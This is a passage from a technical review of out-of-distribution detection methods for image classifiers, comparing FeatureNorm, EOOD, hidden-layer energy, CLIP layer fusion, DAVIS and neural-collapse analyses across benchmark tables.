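All nine results improve with the new norm. In ResNet18 and VGG11, ODIN and energy with this norm also beat FeatureNorm alone, so the paper's best ResNet18 result, 15.99%, comes from this test rather than from its main method, FeatureNorm. AUROC follows the same pattern. In ResNet18, ODIN rises from 94.02% to 97.03%, compared with 94.36% for FeatureNorm.

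The combination can work better because the norm reflects how strongly an image activates the block, while the angles reflect how well the image matches one class. In a made-up example, three images all have a norm of 10 at the last block, and the weight vectors of the three classes have length 1.

| Image | Norm at chosen block | Cosines with the classes | Ordinary energy | Energy with the chosen block's norm |
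| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Familiar image | 10 | 0.8, 0.3, −0.1 | 8.0 | 8.0 |
| House number | 4 | 0.8, 0.3, −0.1 | 8.0 | 3.4 |
| Landscape | 10 | 0.5, 0.4, 0.1 | 5.3 | 5.3 |

Ordinary energy does not separate the house number from the familiar image, and FeatureNorm does not separate the landscape from it. Energy with the replaced norm gives both unfamiliar images a lower score than the familiar one. Places365 may be a real example of the landscape case, but Yu and colleagues report only averages for this test, so readers cannot check whether the improvement comes from Places365.

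With ODIN, the effect is close to a simple multiplication. Dividing the logits by 1,000 makes them so small that the winning probability among ten classes is approximately

(1/10) · (1 + (v_max − v_mean) / 1000)

where v_max is the largest logit and v_mean is the average. Both are proportional to n, so apart from the pixel shift ODIN ranks images by n times a quantity that depends only on the angles and the class weights. The ranking would be the same if all the norms were ten times larger. This isn't true of MSP and energy, and Yu and colleagues do not say whether they rescaled the new norm to match the old one. Some of the differences between the three scores could therefore come from scale.

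In WRN28, FeatureNorm alone is clearly better than every combination. It already separates the groups with an AUROC of 97.33%, so multiplying it by a less reliable signal probably adds more noise than information. The choice between the norm alone and the combination therefore depends on the network, and Yu and colleagues offer no way to decide without real unfamiliar images. They also did not try the replacement in ResNet50, where FeatureNorm alone had performed less well.

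### Near data

The largest gap in this evidence is the lack of near-OOD results for CIFAR-10. Haas, Yolland and Rabus (2023), in *Exploring Simple, High Quality Out-of-Distribution Detection with L2 Normalization*, list FeatureNorm with a ResNet18 at an AUROC of 97.8% on SVHN but only 74.5% on CIFAR-100, and write that the method "does not work well with near-OOD data". They say they took the figures for other methods from the original papers, but Yu and colleagues report 98.65% for SVHN and give no result for CIFAR-100, so it is unclear where the 97.8% and 74.5% come from.

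If 74.5% is roughly right, FeatureNorm would be a poor choice for near data. *An Information-Theoretic Framework for Feature Construction in Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) reports that even MSP reaches 88.0% on the near sets of OpenOOD with a ResNet18.

The norm from the chosen block might even be worse than the norm from the last block at detecting objects from other classes. Haas and colleagues measured the length of the last block's feature vector in a normally trained ResNet18 and found an AUROC of 77.8% on SVHN (house numbers) and 81.0% on CIFAR-100 (objects from other classes). Compared with the figures they list for FeatureNorm, this would mean that choosing an earlier block gains 20 points on SVHN and loses 6 or 7 on CIFAR-100. The comparison is rough because their networks differ from those of Yu and colleagues in training and in some components.

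A loss of this kind is plausible because the wheels of a bus or the fur and legs of a wolf activate filters trained on trucks and dogs. In *Bounding Box Anomaly Scoring for simple and efficient Out-of-Distribution detection* (2026), adding shallower layers to a different detector improved far detection up to a point on both CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, but near detection stayed the same or got worse.

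Haas and colleagues also made the last block's norm useful by retraining the network. During training, they divided each feature vector by its length before passing it to the classifier. At test time, they used the vector's original length as the score. In a ResNet18, this raised AUROC to 97.4% on SVHN and 88.7% on CIFAR-100, while classification accuracy fell from 93.7% to 92.6%. Ordinary training is therefore at least partly why the last block's norm otherwise detects unfamiliar images poorly.

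### How far to trust the rival scores

Some of the competing methods in Yu and colleagues' tests did so badly that their settings or code are suspect. The clearest case is GradNorm, a score based on the size of the network's gradients. In the supplement's ResNet18 results, it has an FPR95 of exactly 100% on all six sets and an AUROC of about 46%, slightly worse than chance.

*DAVIS* (Hassan, Ngo and colleagues, 2026) reports an FPR95 of 33% and an AUROC of 93% for GradNorm on a ResNet-18 with the same six sets. Its result for ReAct on a WideResNet-28 also differs greatly, at 28% instead of 86%. FeatureNorm's lead over energy and ODIN is easier to believe, because neither did unusually badly.

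The two groups' FPR95 figures for energy differ by about six points on each network, even though energy has no settings to tune in this form. Hassan and colleagues report 35.6% for ResNet-18 and 22.4% for the WideResNet, while Yu and colleagues report 29.7% and 28.7%. Differences in how the networks were trained probably explain most of this gap. A lead of six points or less between methods from different papers is therefore not meaningful.

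Results on other benchmarks disagree even more. ASH has an AUROC of 78.5% on far data for CIFAR-10 in *OpenOOD v1.5*, but 96.0% in the tests by Hassan and colleagues. Both used a ResNet-18, but with different unfamiliar sets and possibly different versions of ASH. *AdaSCALE* (2025) reports that methods of this type do well on ImageNet but seem to underperform on CIFAR. The lowest FPR95 on far data for CIFAR-10 in that paper is 33.1%, only about 1.4 points lower than MSP's.

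### Later results

Very few researchers seem to have rerun FeatureNorm. Haas and colleagues list it, but it is unclear whether they reran it. Hassan and colleagues reproduced nine earlier methods, but not FeatureNorm. It does not appear to have a published result on OpenOOD.

FeatureNorm would probably be competitive on OpenOOD's far sets for CIFAR-10, but not clearly ahead. This is a rough guess, because the existing figures cover only three of the four sets: SVHN, Textures and Places365. Averaged over these three, FeatureNorm in ResNet18 has an AUROC of 91.9% and energy 91.6%. The fourth set is MNIST, whose plain digits should be easy for FeatureNorm. In OpenOOD v1.5, KNN averages 93.0% over all four sets.

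The next table compares the 2022 results of Yu and colleagues with the 2026 results of Hassan and colleagues on the six sets that both groups used for CIFAR-10.

| Score | Year of tests | ResNet18 FPR95 | WRN28 FPR95 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Energy | 2022 | 29.66 | 28.65 |
| FeatureNorm | 2022 | 25.67 | 13.53 |
| ODIN with the chosen block's norm | 2022 | 15.99 | 23.71 |
| Energy | 2026 | 35.61 | 22.44 |
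| KNN | 2026 | 30.43 | 16.21 |
| SCALE | 2026 | 21.74 | 19.35 |
| DAVIS with DICE | 2026 | 10.46 | 9.28 |

In WRN28, FeatureNorm's result still compares well with those of the newer scores, and only DAVIS is clearly lower. In ResNet18, FeatureNorm is well behind DAVIS and probably no better than SCALE, which multiplies the feature vector by a factor computed from the vector's own activations.

DAVIS uses the last block. Its simplest version replaces each channel's average with the channel's largest activation and computes the logits with the original classifier weights. The version in the table also applies DICE. Yu and colleagues found that the last block's norm hardly separates familiar from unfamiliar images in ResNet18, yet Hassan and colleagues get an AUROC of 97.9% from the activations of the same block in their own ResNet-18. So the block still contains the information needed to detect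 most of these images, but its overall norm does not capture it. The norm-replacement test is consistent with this, since its scores also take their angles from the last block.

For ResNet50 on ImageNet, FeatureNorm is now far behind SCALE and ASH. *Scaling for Training Time and Post-hoc Out-of-distribution Detection Enhancement* (2023), which introduced SCALE, reports an average FPR95 of 20.05% for SCALE and 22.80% for ASH on the same four unfamiliar sets. FeatureNorm's average is 35.45%. The paper's figures for ReAct and DICE match those in the table by Yu and colleagues, so the comparison is fairly direct. Combining DAVIS with SCALE gives about 20.2% on those sets, which does not improve on the original SCALE result.

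No method leads on every dataset. *An Information-Theoretic Framework for Feature Construction in Out-of-Distribution Detection*, which uses the OpenOOD sets, ranks KNN first on CIFAR-10 and sixteenth on ImageNet. *Perturb and Correct* (2026) reports a more recent CIFAR-10 result, with an AUROC of 91.6% on near data and 95.1% on far data, and FPR95 of 33.1% and 18.2%. It builds an ensemble from a single trained network by varying one block while preserving the network's predictions on familiar data. Its ResNet-18 uses the BN-ReLU-Conv order, which also helped FeatureNorm. Like FeatureNorm, the method has to choose a block without seeing unfamiliar images, but it uses the classification loss on held-out familiar images, whereas FeatureNorm compares familiar images with shuffled ones.

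## Layer choice with other scores and in transformers

The evidence for reading an earlier block comes from one score and the four convolutional networks in which Yu and colleagues' algorithm chose such a block. Since 2025, several groups have tried other scores at many depths, and some have tested vision transformers. Hidden layers keep much of their advantage on far data, but none of the selection rules these groups tried reliably finds the best layer.

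### Scoring a block by the information it discards

EOOD, the method of Yang and colleagues, keeps the jigsaw selection and replaces the norm with conditional entropy. Entropy measures how unpredictable a set of numbers is. For an image x and block l, the score is

f(x, l) = H(Bₗ₋₁ | Bₗ) = H(Bₗ₋₁, Bₗ) − H(Bₗ)

where Bₗ is the feature map after block l, and H(Bₗ₋₁, Bₗ) is the entropy of the two neighbouring maps taken together. The subtraction leaves the uncertainty about the block's input that remains once its output is known. A block that passes its input on almost unchanged has a low value, and one that discards a lot has a high value. A high value counts as a sign of a familiar image, since the network learned what to discard from familiar images.

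Entropy depends on the size of the activations. Multiplying a continuous variable by a factor a raises its entropy by log a, so larger activations in both maps also raise the conditional entropy. EOOD may therefore partly measure a damped version of the norm.

To choose the block, Yang and colleagues divide the average absolute difference in entropy between images and their shuffled copies by the largest such difference. This ratio favors uniform differences over large ones. Differences of 0.1 for every image give a ratio of 1, while differences of 1, 2, 3 and 6 for four images give only 0.5, although each is at least ten times larger. Taking the absolute value also removes the information about which group has the higher entropy, so the method could choose a block that ranks the two groups the wrong way round.

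In a WideResNet-28 trained on CIFAR-10, the method picked block 10 of 12 whether the jigsaws were 2×2, 3×3 or 4×4. In a WideResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, it picked block 12 of 16. Yang and colleagues report that these blocks also detected real unfamiliar images best. FeatureNorm's algorithm picked block 11 in its WideResNet-28, so the best block depends on both the score and the network.

Yang and colleagues did not test FeatureNorm, but their paper and Yu and colleagues' have five unfamiliar sets in common. The two papers' energy figures for VGG11 agree to the second decimal on all five, and those for WideResNet-28 agree on all but LSUN crop. The papers probably used the same trained networks, which would make this comparison more direct than most. The table gives the FPR95.

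| Unfamiliar set | VGG11: FeatureNorm | VGG11: EOOD | WRN28: FeatureNorm | WRN28: EOOD |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SVHN | 8.84 | 22.58 | 3.83 | 11.68 |
| Textures | 24.62 | 34.47 | 14.23 | 22.71 |
| LSUN crop | 3.38 | 11.59 | 0.32 | 12.37 |
| LSUN resize | 71.17 | 25.50 | 8.13 | 32.75 |
| iSUN | 62.80 | 21.54 | 5.98 | 24.63 |
| Average | 34.16 | 23.14 | 6.50 | 20.83 |

FeatureNorm does better than EOOD on every set in WideResNet-28 and on three of the five in VGG11. EOOD's overall lead in VGG11 comes entirely from the shrunken scenes, where excess norm from the shallow blocks makes FeatureNorm fail. FeatureNorm is therefore the better signal where it works, but its failures are more severe than EOOD's.

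Results for the rival scores need more caution. With WideResNet-28 on SVHN, ReAct's FPR95 is 15.92% in Yang and colleagues' table but 98.31% in Yu and colleagues' table, which is worse than random guessing. The energy figures match exactly in this case, so the difference probably comes from how one group set up ReAct. Yang and colleagues' average of 33% for ReAct is close to Hassan and colleagues' average, which suggests that the problem is in Yu and colleagues' setup.

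EOOD also does well on CIFAR-100 with VGG16, where its average FPR95 is 43.4%, compared with 72.4% for the next best score. That is a relative reduction of 40%, not the 52% that Yang and colleagues state in their text. On ImageNet, EOOD roughly ties with TFEM, which limits features to their typical range. EOOD is four points better with WideResNet-50 and two points worse with VGG16.

### The best hidden layer in hindsight

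A selection rule can do no better than the best layer available to it. In *Leveraging Intermediate Representations for Better Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Guglielmo and Masana estimated this limit by computing an energy at each hidden layer. They applied the usual formula to that layer's activations instead of the logits. An oracle with access to the test answers then picked the layer that best separated familiar from unfamiliar images.

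This hidden-layer energy, the logarithm of the summed exponentials of the activations, works like a soft maximum. The last block of ResNet18 has 512 × 4 × 4 = 8,192 activations. If all of them are zero, the energy is 9.01. Raising one activation to 5 gives 9.03, and raising it to 12 gives 12.05. Strong peaks therefore raise the score while weak ones barely change it, so it resembles the maximum norm that Yu and colleagues tried.

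The next table gives the AUROC of the logit energy, followed by that of the best hidden layer. The ResNet is a ResNet50 on ImageNet-1K and a ResNet18 on the other datasets.

| Familiar set | Unfamiliar data | ResNet | EfficientNet-B7 | ViT-B/16 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CIFAR-10 | Near | 87.58 → 90.25 | 97.39 → 87.43 | 90.91 → 79.38 |
| CIFAR-10 | Far | 91.21 → 96.00 | 98.91 → 99.74 | 93.90 → 96.14 |
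| CIFAR-100 | Near | 80.91 → 71.57 | 87.46 → 84.21 | 88.81 → 81.38 |
| CIFAR-100 | Far | 79.77 → 86.08 | 86.91 → 99.80 | 87.23 → 97.98 |
| ImageNet-200 | Near | 82.50 → 86.72 | 75.02 → 78.83 | 69.72 → 62.19 |
| ImageNet-200 | Far | 90.86 → 76.13 | 86.53 → 93.02 | 83.49 → 81.40 |
| ImageNet-1K | Near | 75.89 → 79.04 | 65.16 → 85.24 | 62.93 → 74.06 |
| ImageNet-1K | Far | 89.47 → 89.75 | 81.65 → 94.49 | 78.71 → 88.43 |

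On far data, the best hidden layer beats the logits in ten of twelve cases. On near data, it wins only six of twelve, and on the two CIFAR sets it loses five of six. An oracle with access to the correct answers chose this layer from the hidden layers alone, excluding the logits. Where it lost, no rule for selecting a hidden layer could have beaten the logits with this score.

The vision transformer shows the same split on CIFAR, gaining on far data and losing 7 to 12 points on near data. On ImageNet-1K it gains about ten points on both, but its baseline is low, with logit energy reaching an AUROC of only 63% on near data. In ResNet50 the oracle gains 0.3 points on far data, which fits the small margin in ResNet50's NormRatios and suggests that FeatureNorm trails ReAct there for reasons other than a badly chosen block.

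FeatureNorm already comes fairly close to the oracle's ceiling on CIFAR-10. Averaged over SVHN, Textures and Places365, the oracle's AUROC in ResNet18 is 94.7%, against 91.9% for FeatureNorm in a different ResNet18. On SVHN alone, FeatureNorm's 98.65% is about equal to the oracle's 98.46%, even though FeatureNorm selects its block using shuffled images.

The oracle has another unfair advantage, because Guglielmo and Masana reported whichever direction of the gap was right for each layer. The NormRatio doesn't require choosing a direction, since it rarely selects blocks that respond more strongly to shuffled copies, but it also passes over layers where a reversed gap separates the groups well.

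### Using all the layers at once

Combining all layers might avoid the need to choose one when the best layer varies between unfamiliar sets. Guglielmo and Masana collected the energies of all layers into one vector per image and measured how unusual that vector was in three ways: its Mahalanobis distance from the class averages, its distance to the nearest training images (KNN), and the error of a small autoencoder, a network that learns to compress and restore such vectors. They compared the results with MDSEns, an older method that combines Mahalanobis distances computed from the features of several layers. The table gives the AUROCs for ResNet18 with CIFAR-10 as the familiar set.

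| Score | Near | Far | Places365 | Textures |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Energy of the logits | 87.58 | 91.21 | 89.25 | 89.47 |
| Best hidden layer (oracle) | 90.25 | 96.00 | 92.13 | 93.50 |
| All energies, KNN | 85.09 | 88.98 | 86.01 | 87.46 |
| All energies, autoencoder | 81.77 | 86.24 | 83.27 | 84.13 |
| All energies, Mahalanobis | 66.53 | 87.59 | 63.73 | 93.32 |
| MDSEns | 60.43 | 73.90 | 66.56 | 52.47 |

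None of the combinations beats the logits on average. The Mahalanobis version beats them on MNIST, SVHN and Textures but loses 25 points on Places365. (The paper's text attributes these three gains to KNN, but its table shows them for Mahalanobis.) MDSEns varies most across datasets, from 99% on MNIST to about chance on Textures.

One possible reason is that early layers add a lot of information about colour and contrast. This helps with digits and house numbers, but natural scenes share those properties with the familiar photographs, so the extra features mostly add noise. However, two methods did gain from combining layers: LA-OOD, which first fits a detector to each layer, and the method of Krumpl and colleagues, which first equalizes the layers' scales.

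Early layers are more clearly useful for detecting corrupted images. Guglielmo and Masana treated CIFAR-10 test images with 19 kinds of corruption as unfamiliar, and the best hidden layer outperformed the logits on every one. AUROC rose from 84% to nearly 100% for Gaussian noise and from 57% to 83% for changed brightness. Whether this is a benefit depends on the application, because the classifier may well still label a slightly brighter photograph of a frog correctly.

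They also trained a network with an extra loss to push apart the energies of familiar images and real outliers from ImageNet at every convolutional layer. On far data for CIFAR-10, the AUROC rose to 98.5%, from 90.4% for the best hidden layer of an ordinarily trained network. Classification accuracy fell from 82.3% to 78.2%, and the method needs outlier images for training, which post-hoc detectors are designed to work without.

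### Single layers and fusion in CLIP

CLIP is a model that OpenAI trained to match photographs with their captions. It can classify images without further training by comparing an image's vector with the vectors of phrases such as "a photo of a frog". Maximum concept matching (MCM), the CLIP counterpart of MSP, turns these similarities into probabilities with a softmax and uses the largest one to detect unfamiliar images.

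*Mysteries of the Deep* applies scores of this kind at each depth of seven types of vision model, including CLIP and transformers trained on class labels. It reports that single intermediate layers bring marginal gains at best. This does not necessarily contradict the oracle results, because the two experiments measure different things. Guglielmo and Masana scored the raw activations, while *Mysteries of the Deep* passes each layer's output through the classifier or projection that the model learned for its final layer. An early layer may hold useful signals that the final projection cannot extract. The result therefore shows that early layers are poor at naming classes, but it provides little information about the size of their activations.

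Fusion, which averages the MCM scores of up to five layers and always includes the last, did better. In the smaller CLIP models, it cut the average FPR95 on the four usual ImageNet sets from 42.3% to 30.7% (ViT-B/16) and from 45.6% to 29.0% (ViT-B/32). It made almost no difference in the larger ViT-L/14 (37.2% to 37.1%), and supervised transformers also gained little. The paper attributes the gains in the smaller CLIP models to layers that differ but still tend to predict the same class, so their scores add information without conflicting. In supervised transformers, neighbouring layers are nearly redundant, and the early ones spread their probability almost evenly over the classes.

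The gains were also uneven across sets. With ViT-B/16, FPR95 fell from 57% to 26% on Textures but rose from 37% to 46% on SUN. On two near sets for ImageNet, average AUROC rose from 68.1% to 75.7%, so near data does not always show the losses seen in the CIFAR oracle results.

The method chooses which layers to fuse using only unlabelled familiar images. A 12-layer model has 562 combinations that contain the last layer and at most four others. The method builds a histogram of each combination's scores on the familiar images and picks the combination whose histogram has the lowest entropy, meaning the most concentrated scores.

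This rule uses only the spread of the familiar images' scores and no unfamiliar images, whereas the NormRatio ignores spread. A combination that gave every image the same score would have zero entropy, yet it would detect nothing. Picking the layers at random did about as well on average, though with more variation, which suggests that most of the gain comes from fusing layers rather than from how they are chosen.

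The rule is also sensitive to the number of histogram bins when familiar images are scarce. Rai, Di Salvo and colleagues (2026), in *Layer Selection in VLMs for Zero-Shot OOD Detection via Multi-Resolution Entropy Estimation*, tested it on CLIP-type models trained on medical images. On brain scans, with fewer than 1,000 familiar images, changing the number of bins moved the AUROC by up to 19.3%. To reduce this sensitivity, they compute the entropy with 4, 8, 16, 32 and 64 bins and average the five values.

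Their results also show how much the best layer depends on the kind of image. In UniMedCLIP, one of the two models, early layers worked best for microscope images of tissue, where texture matters most, and middle layers worked best for brain scans, where anatomy matters most. On the far sets for brain scans, the last layer's MCM score had an AUROC of 8.6%, so it separated the groups well but in the wrong direction. The averaged-entropy choice raised the AUROC to 99.2%.

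Rai and colleagues call their comparisons on the other model, BioMedCLIP, less conclusive. On tissue images, the averaged-entropy choice raised the result on far data from 46.3% with the last layer alone to 99.5%, but lowered it on near data from 52.7%, about chance, to 36.4%.

### A different set of layers for each image

All of these rules fix the layers once and then use them for every image. De la Jara, Rodriguez-Opazo and Ranasinghe (2026), in *Not All Layers Are Equal*, who also worked on *Mysteries of the Deep*, let the choice vary from image to image. Their method, Voyager, leaves CLIP unchanged and works as follows:

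1. Compute a confidence score at each of the 12 layers of ViT-B/16.
2. Average the scores over each subset that contains the last layer and up to eight others. There are 1,981 such subsets.
3. For each subset, find the boundary that keeps 95% of a few familiar images, four per class.
4. Train a small network, the router, to pick the subsets that place familiar images furthest above the boundary and outliers furthest below it.
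5. For a new image, use the average score of the subset that the router picks.

The deployed version averages the results of five routers. The outliers are 5,078 photographs from Wikimedia Commons, found by searching for words at least two steps away from any familiar class in WordNet, a dictionary of related concepts. So the method uses real unfamiliar images, but not the test sets.

On ImageNet, Voyager has an average FPR95 of 18.9%, compared with 30.7% for the fixed fusion of *Mysteries of the Deep*. The fixed fusion is still slightly better on Textures (25.5% against 28.0%). This comparison also mixes two changes, because Voyager's layer scores add information from local patches of the image. A separate test changes only the way of choosing among the same subsets:

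| Choice of layers | Average FPR95 |
| --- | --- |
| Last layer only | 45.64 |
| One fixed subset, chosen with the web images | 34.60 |
| For each image, the subset with the highest score | 28.93 |
| For each image, the router's choice | 18.86 |
| For each image, an oracle's choice | 7.06 |

The fixed subset's large gain over the last layer here nearly disappears when it is compared with GL-MCM, a published last-layer score of the same type that De la Jara and colleagues list at 35.25%. Relative to GL-MCM, nearly all the improvement comes from choosing layers for each image.

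De la Jara and colleagues conclude from that progress that different images need different layers. Another possible explanation is that the router has partly become a detector itself, since step 4 teaches it to recognize outliers and send them to subsets that score them low. For example, if the threshold is 0.3 and two subsets give a strange image scores of 0.5 and 0.2, a router that has learned what web outliers look like can reject the image by choosing the second subset, even if that subset is no more reliable in general. The oracle's 7% has the same weakness, since an oracle that has the labels can always pick the lowest-scoring subset for an unfamiliar image.

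In their comparison of training outliers, FPR95 was 18.9% with the web photographs, 23.7% with the best alternative dataset of outside images, 26.7% with crops cut from the familiar images, and 27.4% with other synthetic outliers made from familiar data. Stand-ins made from familiar images raised FPR95 by about eight points here but still beat fixed fusion.

### Feature norms in transformers

None of these CLIP methods uses the norm. The best evidence on how norms behave in transformers comes from *Mahalanobis++* (Müller and Hein, 2025), which covers 44 ImageNet models, both convolutional and transformer. It examines the features just before the logits, not those at intermediate blocks.

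Their starting point was that the Mahalanobis score works very well in some models and badly in others of equal accuracy. With f as an image's feature vector, the score uses the distance to the nearest class average:

d = (f − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (f − μ_c)

Here μ_c is the average feature vector of class c, and Σ is a covariance matrix shared by all classes, which describes the spread of the features. The formula fits well if the features of each class follow a normal distribution with the same spread. In a space with about a thousand dimensions, such features would have nearly constant norms within a class. But in SwinV2-B, a transformer with 87.1% accuracy on ImageNet, norms varied far more than this, both within and between classes.

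Suppose a one-dimensional feature has a mean of 4 for class A and 20 for class B, and the shared standard deviation is 4, mostly because B varies so much. A blank image with a feature of 0 is only one standard deviation from A, so it looks familiar. A member of B at 32 is three standard deviations from B's mean, so it looks unfamiliar. Müller and Hein found this pattern in SwinV2-B, where images with short feature vectors looked familiar and those with long ones looked unfamiliar, whatever they showed.

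Their remedy is to divide every feature vector by its length before computing anything. On NINCO, a test set for ImageNet models with no familiar objects mislabelled as unfamiliar, FPR95 for SwinV2-B fell from 58% to 31%. Over all 44 models and five test sets, the average fell from 42.5% to 34.9%. Only a ResNet50 and two vision transformers got worse. The two transformers were trained with a recipe called augreg, and their norms were already well behaved.

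Blank and noisy synthetic images produce weak activations and therefore short feature vectors. A short vector indicates an unfamiliar input under FeatureNorm but a familiar one under the unmodified Mahalanobis score. In SwinV2-B, the Mahalanobis score failed on 10 of 17 such image types, meaning that it accepted at least 10% of the images in each as familiar. After normalization, it failed on none.

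FeatureNorm depends on unfamiliar images having smaller norms than familiar ones. Park and colleagues reported this as the typical pattern, but Müller and Hein write that it "does not hold generally" and attribute the pattern largely to simple networks trained for a very long time. Where it fails, a threshold on the norm accepts unfamiliar images even with the best choice of block. Their SwinV2-B results point to a subtler problem, because many unfamiliar images do have short vectors in that network. If one familiar class has an average norm of 10 and another has 20, unfamiliar images with a norm of 12 fall below the second class but above the first, so no single threshold works for both. A separate threshold for each predicted class, which Guarrera and colleagues studied for other scores, might reduce this problem.

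Müller and Hein's main comparison of 16 scores does not include the plain norm, so it does not show how badly the norm would do. An intermediate block of a transformer could also work better than the final features. But FeatureNorm would need some redesign for transformers, because it first sets negative values to zero, on the assumption that a negative value means an inactive filter. That assumption is reasonable for ReLU networks but has no obvious justification in a transformer, where the values passed between layers are routinely of either sign.

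### Keeping the last layer and changing the statistic

DAVIS, Hassan and colleagues' method, starts from a different diagnosis, that average pooling removes a signal the last block still contains. One version takes each channel's maximum, and a second uses μ + γσ, where μ is the channel's average activation, σ is the standard deviation of the channel's activations over positions, and γ is a constant the user sets.

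The second version has a close mathematical link to FeatureNorm. For a channel with k positions and no negative activations, the norm is

a = √k · √(μ² + σ²)

The channels (4, 0, 0, 0) and (1, 1, 1, 1) have norms of 4 and 2 and standard deviations of 1.73 and 0, so with γ = 1 their DAVIS values are 2.73 and 1. Both methods therefore recover the spread that pooling discards. But FeatureNorm averages over all channels equally, while DAVIS can pass its values through the classifier's weights, so each channel counts according to its relevance to a class. This probably explains how DAVIS gets good results from a block whose overall norm barely separates the groups.

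DAVIS also works in Swin-B, a transformer, with ImageNet as the familiar set and five far sets as the unfamiliar data:

| Score | Average FPR95 | Average AUROC |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Energy | 78.48 | 62.45 |
| SCALE | 97.57 | 28.54 |
| KNN | 69.14 | 86.96 |
| GEN | 49.62 | 86.91 |
| DAVIS (maximum) with KNN | 66.67 | 85.48 |
| DAVIS (average and spread) with KNN | 37.17 | 91.59 |

GEN, which computes a kind of entropy from the predicted probabilities, is the best of the older scores on Swin-B. Hassan and colleagues report a 25% reduction relative to GEN, which amounts to 12 percentage points. SCALE is among the best scores for ResNet50 but ranks most unfamiliar images above familiar ones on Swin-B, so a method's performance in convolutional networks is a poor guide to its performance in transformers.

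In Swin-B, the maximum gives little improvement and the spread gives a lot, so the best statistic also depends on the network. Changing the statistic therefore replaces the choice of a block with a choice among a few formulas, plus the constant γ. It also requires a network that averages each channel over image positions before classifying, as Swin does. Many vision transformers instead classify from a single extra token, so DAVIS would first need a new rule for which positions to pool.

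## What the best layer says about where features collapse

Mismatched batch-normalization statistics, shortcuts and the training loss each explain the weak last block in some of the networks that Yu and colleagues tested, but not in all. Another possible explanation is neural collapse, the tendency of a classifier late in training to give nearly identical features to all training images of one class. If features collapse more in the last block than in the block before it, the norm may work best in a block where features already reflect an image's class but still differ between images of the same class.

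### Measuring collapse at a layer

Papyan, Han and Donoho (2020), in *Prevalence of Neural Collapse during the terminal phase of deep learning training*, described four changes in the last layer's features that appear when training continues after the network already classifies every training image correctly:

- **NC1:** The features of each class shrink towards a single point, the class mean.
- **NC2:** The class means, measured from the overall mean, become equally long and spread as far apart in angle as possible.
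- **NC3:** The classifier's weight vector for each class lines up with that class's mean.
- **NC4:** The classifier ends up picking the class whose mean is nearest.

When C class means are spread evenly and as far apart as possible, the cosine between any two is −1/(C − 1). With three classes, the means are 120° apart. With ten, the cosine is about −0.11, so the means are nearly at right angles.

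Parker, Onal and colleagues (2023), in *Neural Collapse in the Intermediate Hidden Layers of Classification Neural Networks*, applied these measures to hidden layers. They pass the training images through the frozen network and flatten each feature map into one long vector h. With μ_c as the average vector of class c and μ_G as the overall average, they compute

Σ_W = average over images of (h − μ_c)(h − μ_c)ᵀ

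Σ_B = average over classes of (μ_c − μ_G)(μ_c − μ_G)ᵀ

NC1 = trace(Σ_B⁺ Σ_W) / C

Σ_W describes the spread within classes and Σ_B the spread between them, so a low NC1 means strong collapse. Σ_B needs a pseudoinverse (⁺) because C class means differ in at most C − 1 directions. The pseudoinverse is zero in all other directions, so NC1 does not measure variation between images that is unrelated to the differences between class means.

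One can also assign each image to the nearest class mean at a layer and count the errors. A third measure, the class-distance normalized variance (CDNV), takes two classes, adds their variances and divides by twice the squared distance between their means. Here are all three for two made-up layers with a single feature and two images in each of two classes:

| | Earlier layer | Later layer |
| --- | --- | --- |
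| Features of class A | 1, 5 | 1, 3 |
| Features of class B | 4, 8 | 7, 9 |
| Spread within classes (Σ_W) | 4 | 1 |
| Spread between classes (Σ_B) | 2.25 | 9 |
| NC1 | 0.89 | 0.06 |
| CDNV | 0.44 | 0.03 |
| Accuracy of the nearest class mean | 50% | 100% |

The image at 5 in the earlier layer belongs to class A, whose mean is 3, but lies closer to class B's mean of 6. Making every feature ten times larger would make FeatureNorm ten times larger but leave all three measures unchanged, so two layers can be equally collapsed yet differ in the size of their activations.

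### Where collapse appears

Parker and colleagues found some collapse in most hidden layers, and more in deeper ones. Their networks included a VGG11 and a ResNet18 trained on CIFAR-10, the same architectures and dataset that Yu and colleagues used. NC1 fell steadily through the shallow layers and then levelled off, while the angles between class means kept growing through the deeper layers. On CIFAR-100, however, the curves were noisy and within-class spread did not fall significantly during training.

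These curves may not carry over to Yu and colleagues' networks. Parker and colleagues trained with squared error, which tends to produce stronger collapse than cross-entropy, and used a fiftieth of the weight decay. They also measured only training images.

*Perturbation Analysis of Neural Collapse* (2022) reports that the deepest features are usually more collapsed than intermediate ones, though they do not collapse completely. *Controlling Neural Collapse Enhances Out-of-Distribution Detection and Transfer Learning* (Harun, Gallardo and Kanan, 2025) reports that Rangamani and colleagues (2023) found varying degrees of collapse across the last several layers, and that the collapsed layers had lower-rank weights and features.

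*On the Implicit Bias Towards Depth Minimization in Deep Neural Networks* (Galanti, Galanti and Ben-Shaul, 2022) defines a network's effective depth as the first layer at which assigning each training image to the class with the nearest mean gives an error rate of at most ε. If the error rates at layers 1 to 6 are 60%, 35%, 12%, 3%, 0.5% and 0%, the effective depth for ε = 1% is 5.

They found that sufficiently deep networks trained on the same data reach about the same effective depth, however many layers they have. This depth grows as more of the training labels become random, because the network must then separate images by labels unrelated to the images' content. They also note that the last layer collapses even when labels are random, so collapse there is not evidence that the network generalizes.

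Masarczyk, Ostaszewski and colleagues (2023), in *The Tunnel Effect*, found a similar division using linear probes, which are simple classifiers trained on the output of one layer. They call the early layers the extractor, since these build features that a linear probe can classify. The later layers form the tunnel, which compresses the features and adds little accuracy. The tunnel begins where a probe reaches 95% of the network's final accuracy:

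| Network | Training data | Layer where the tunnel begins |
| --- | --- | --- |
| VGG-16 | CIFAR-10 | 7 of 16 |
| VGG-19 | CIFAR-10 | 7 of 19 |
| VGG-19 | CIFAR-100 | 8 of 19 |
| ResNet18 | CIFAR-10 | 13 of 18 |
| ResNet34 | CIFAR-10 | 20 of 34 |
| ResNet34 | CIFAR-100 | 29 of 34 |

Adding layers lengthens the tunnel in plain networks, and training on more classes shortens it. In a VGG-19 trained on CIFAR-10, each class's cluster contracts inside the tunnel and the cluster centres move apart. The rank of the features, roughly the number of directions in which they vary, falls to about the number of classes.

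Masarczyk and colleagues then trained probes on ten CIFAR-100 classes, using the features of networks trained on CIFAR-10. In most experiments, the probes did best with features from the last layer before the tunnel. So the tunnel discards information that helps classify images from unfamiliar classes, but the experiments did not test whether a detector can recognize those images as unfamiliar.

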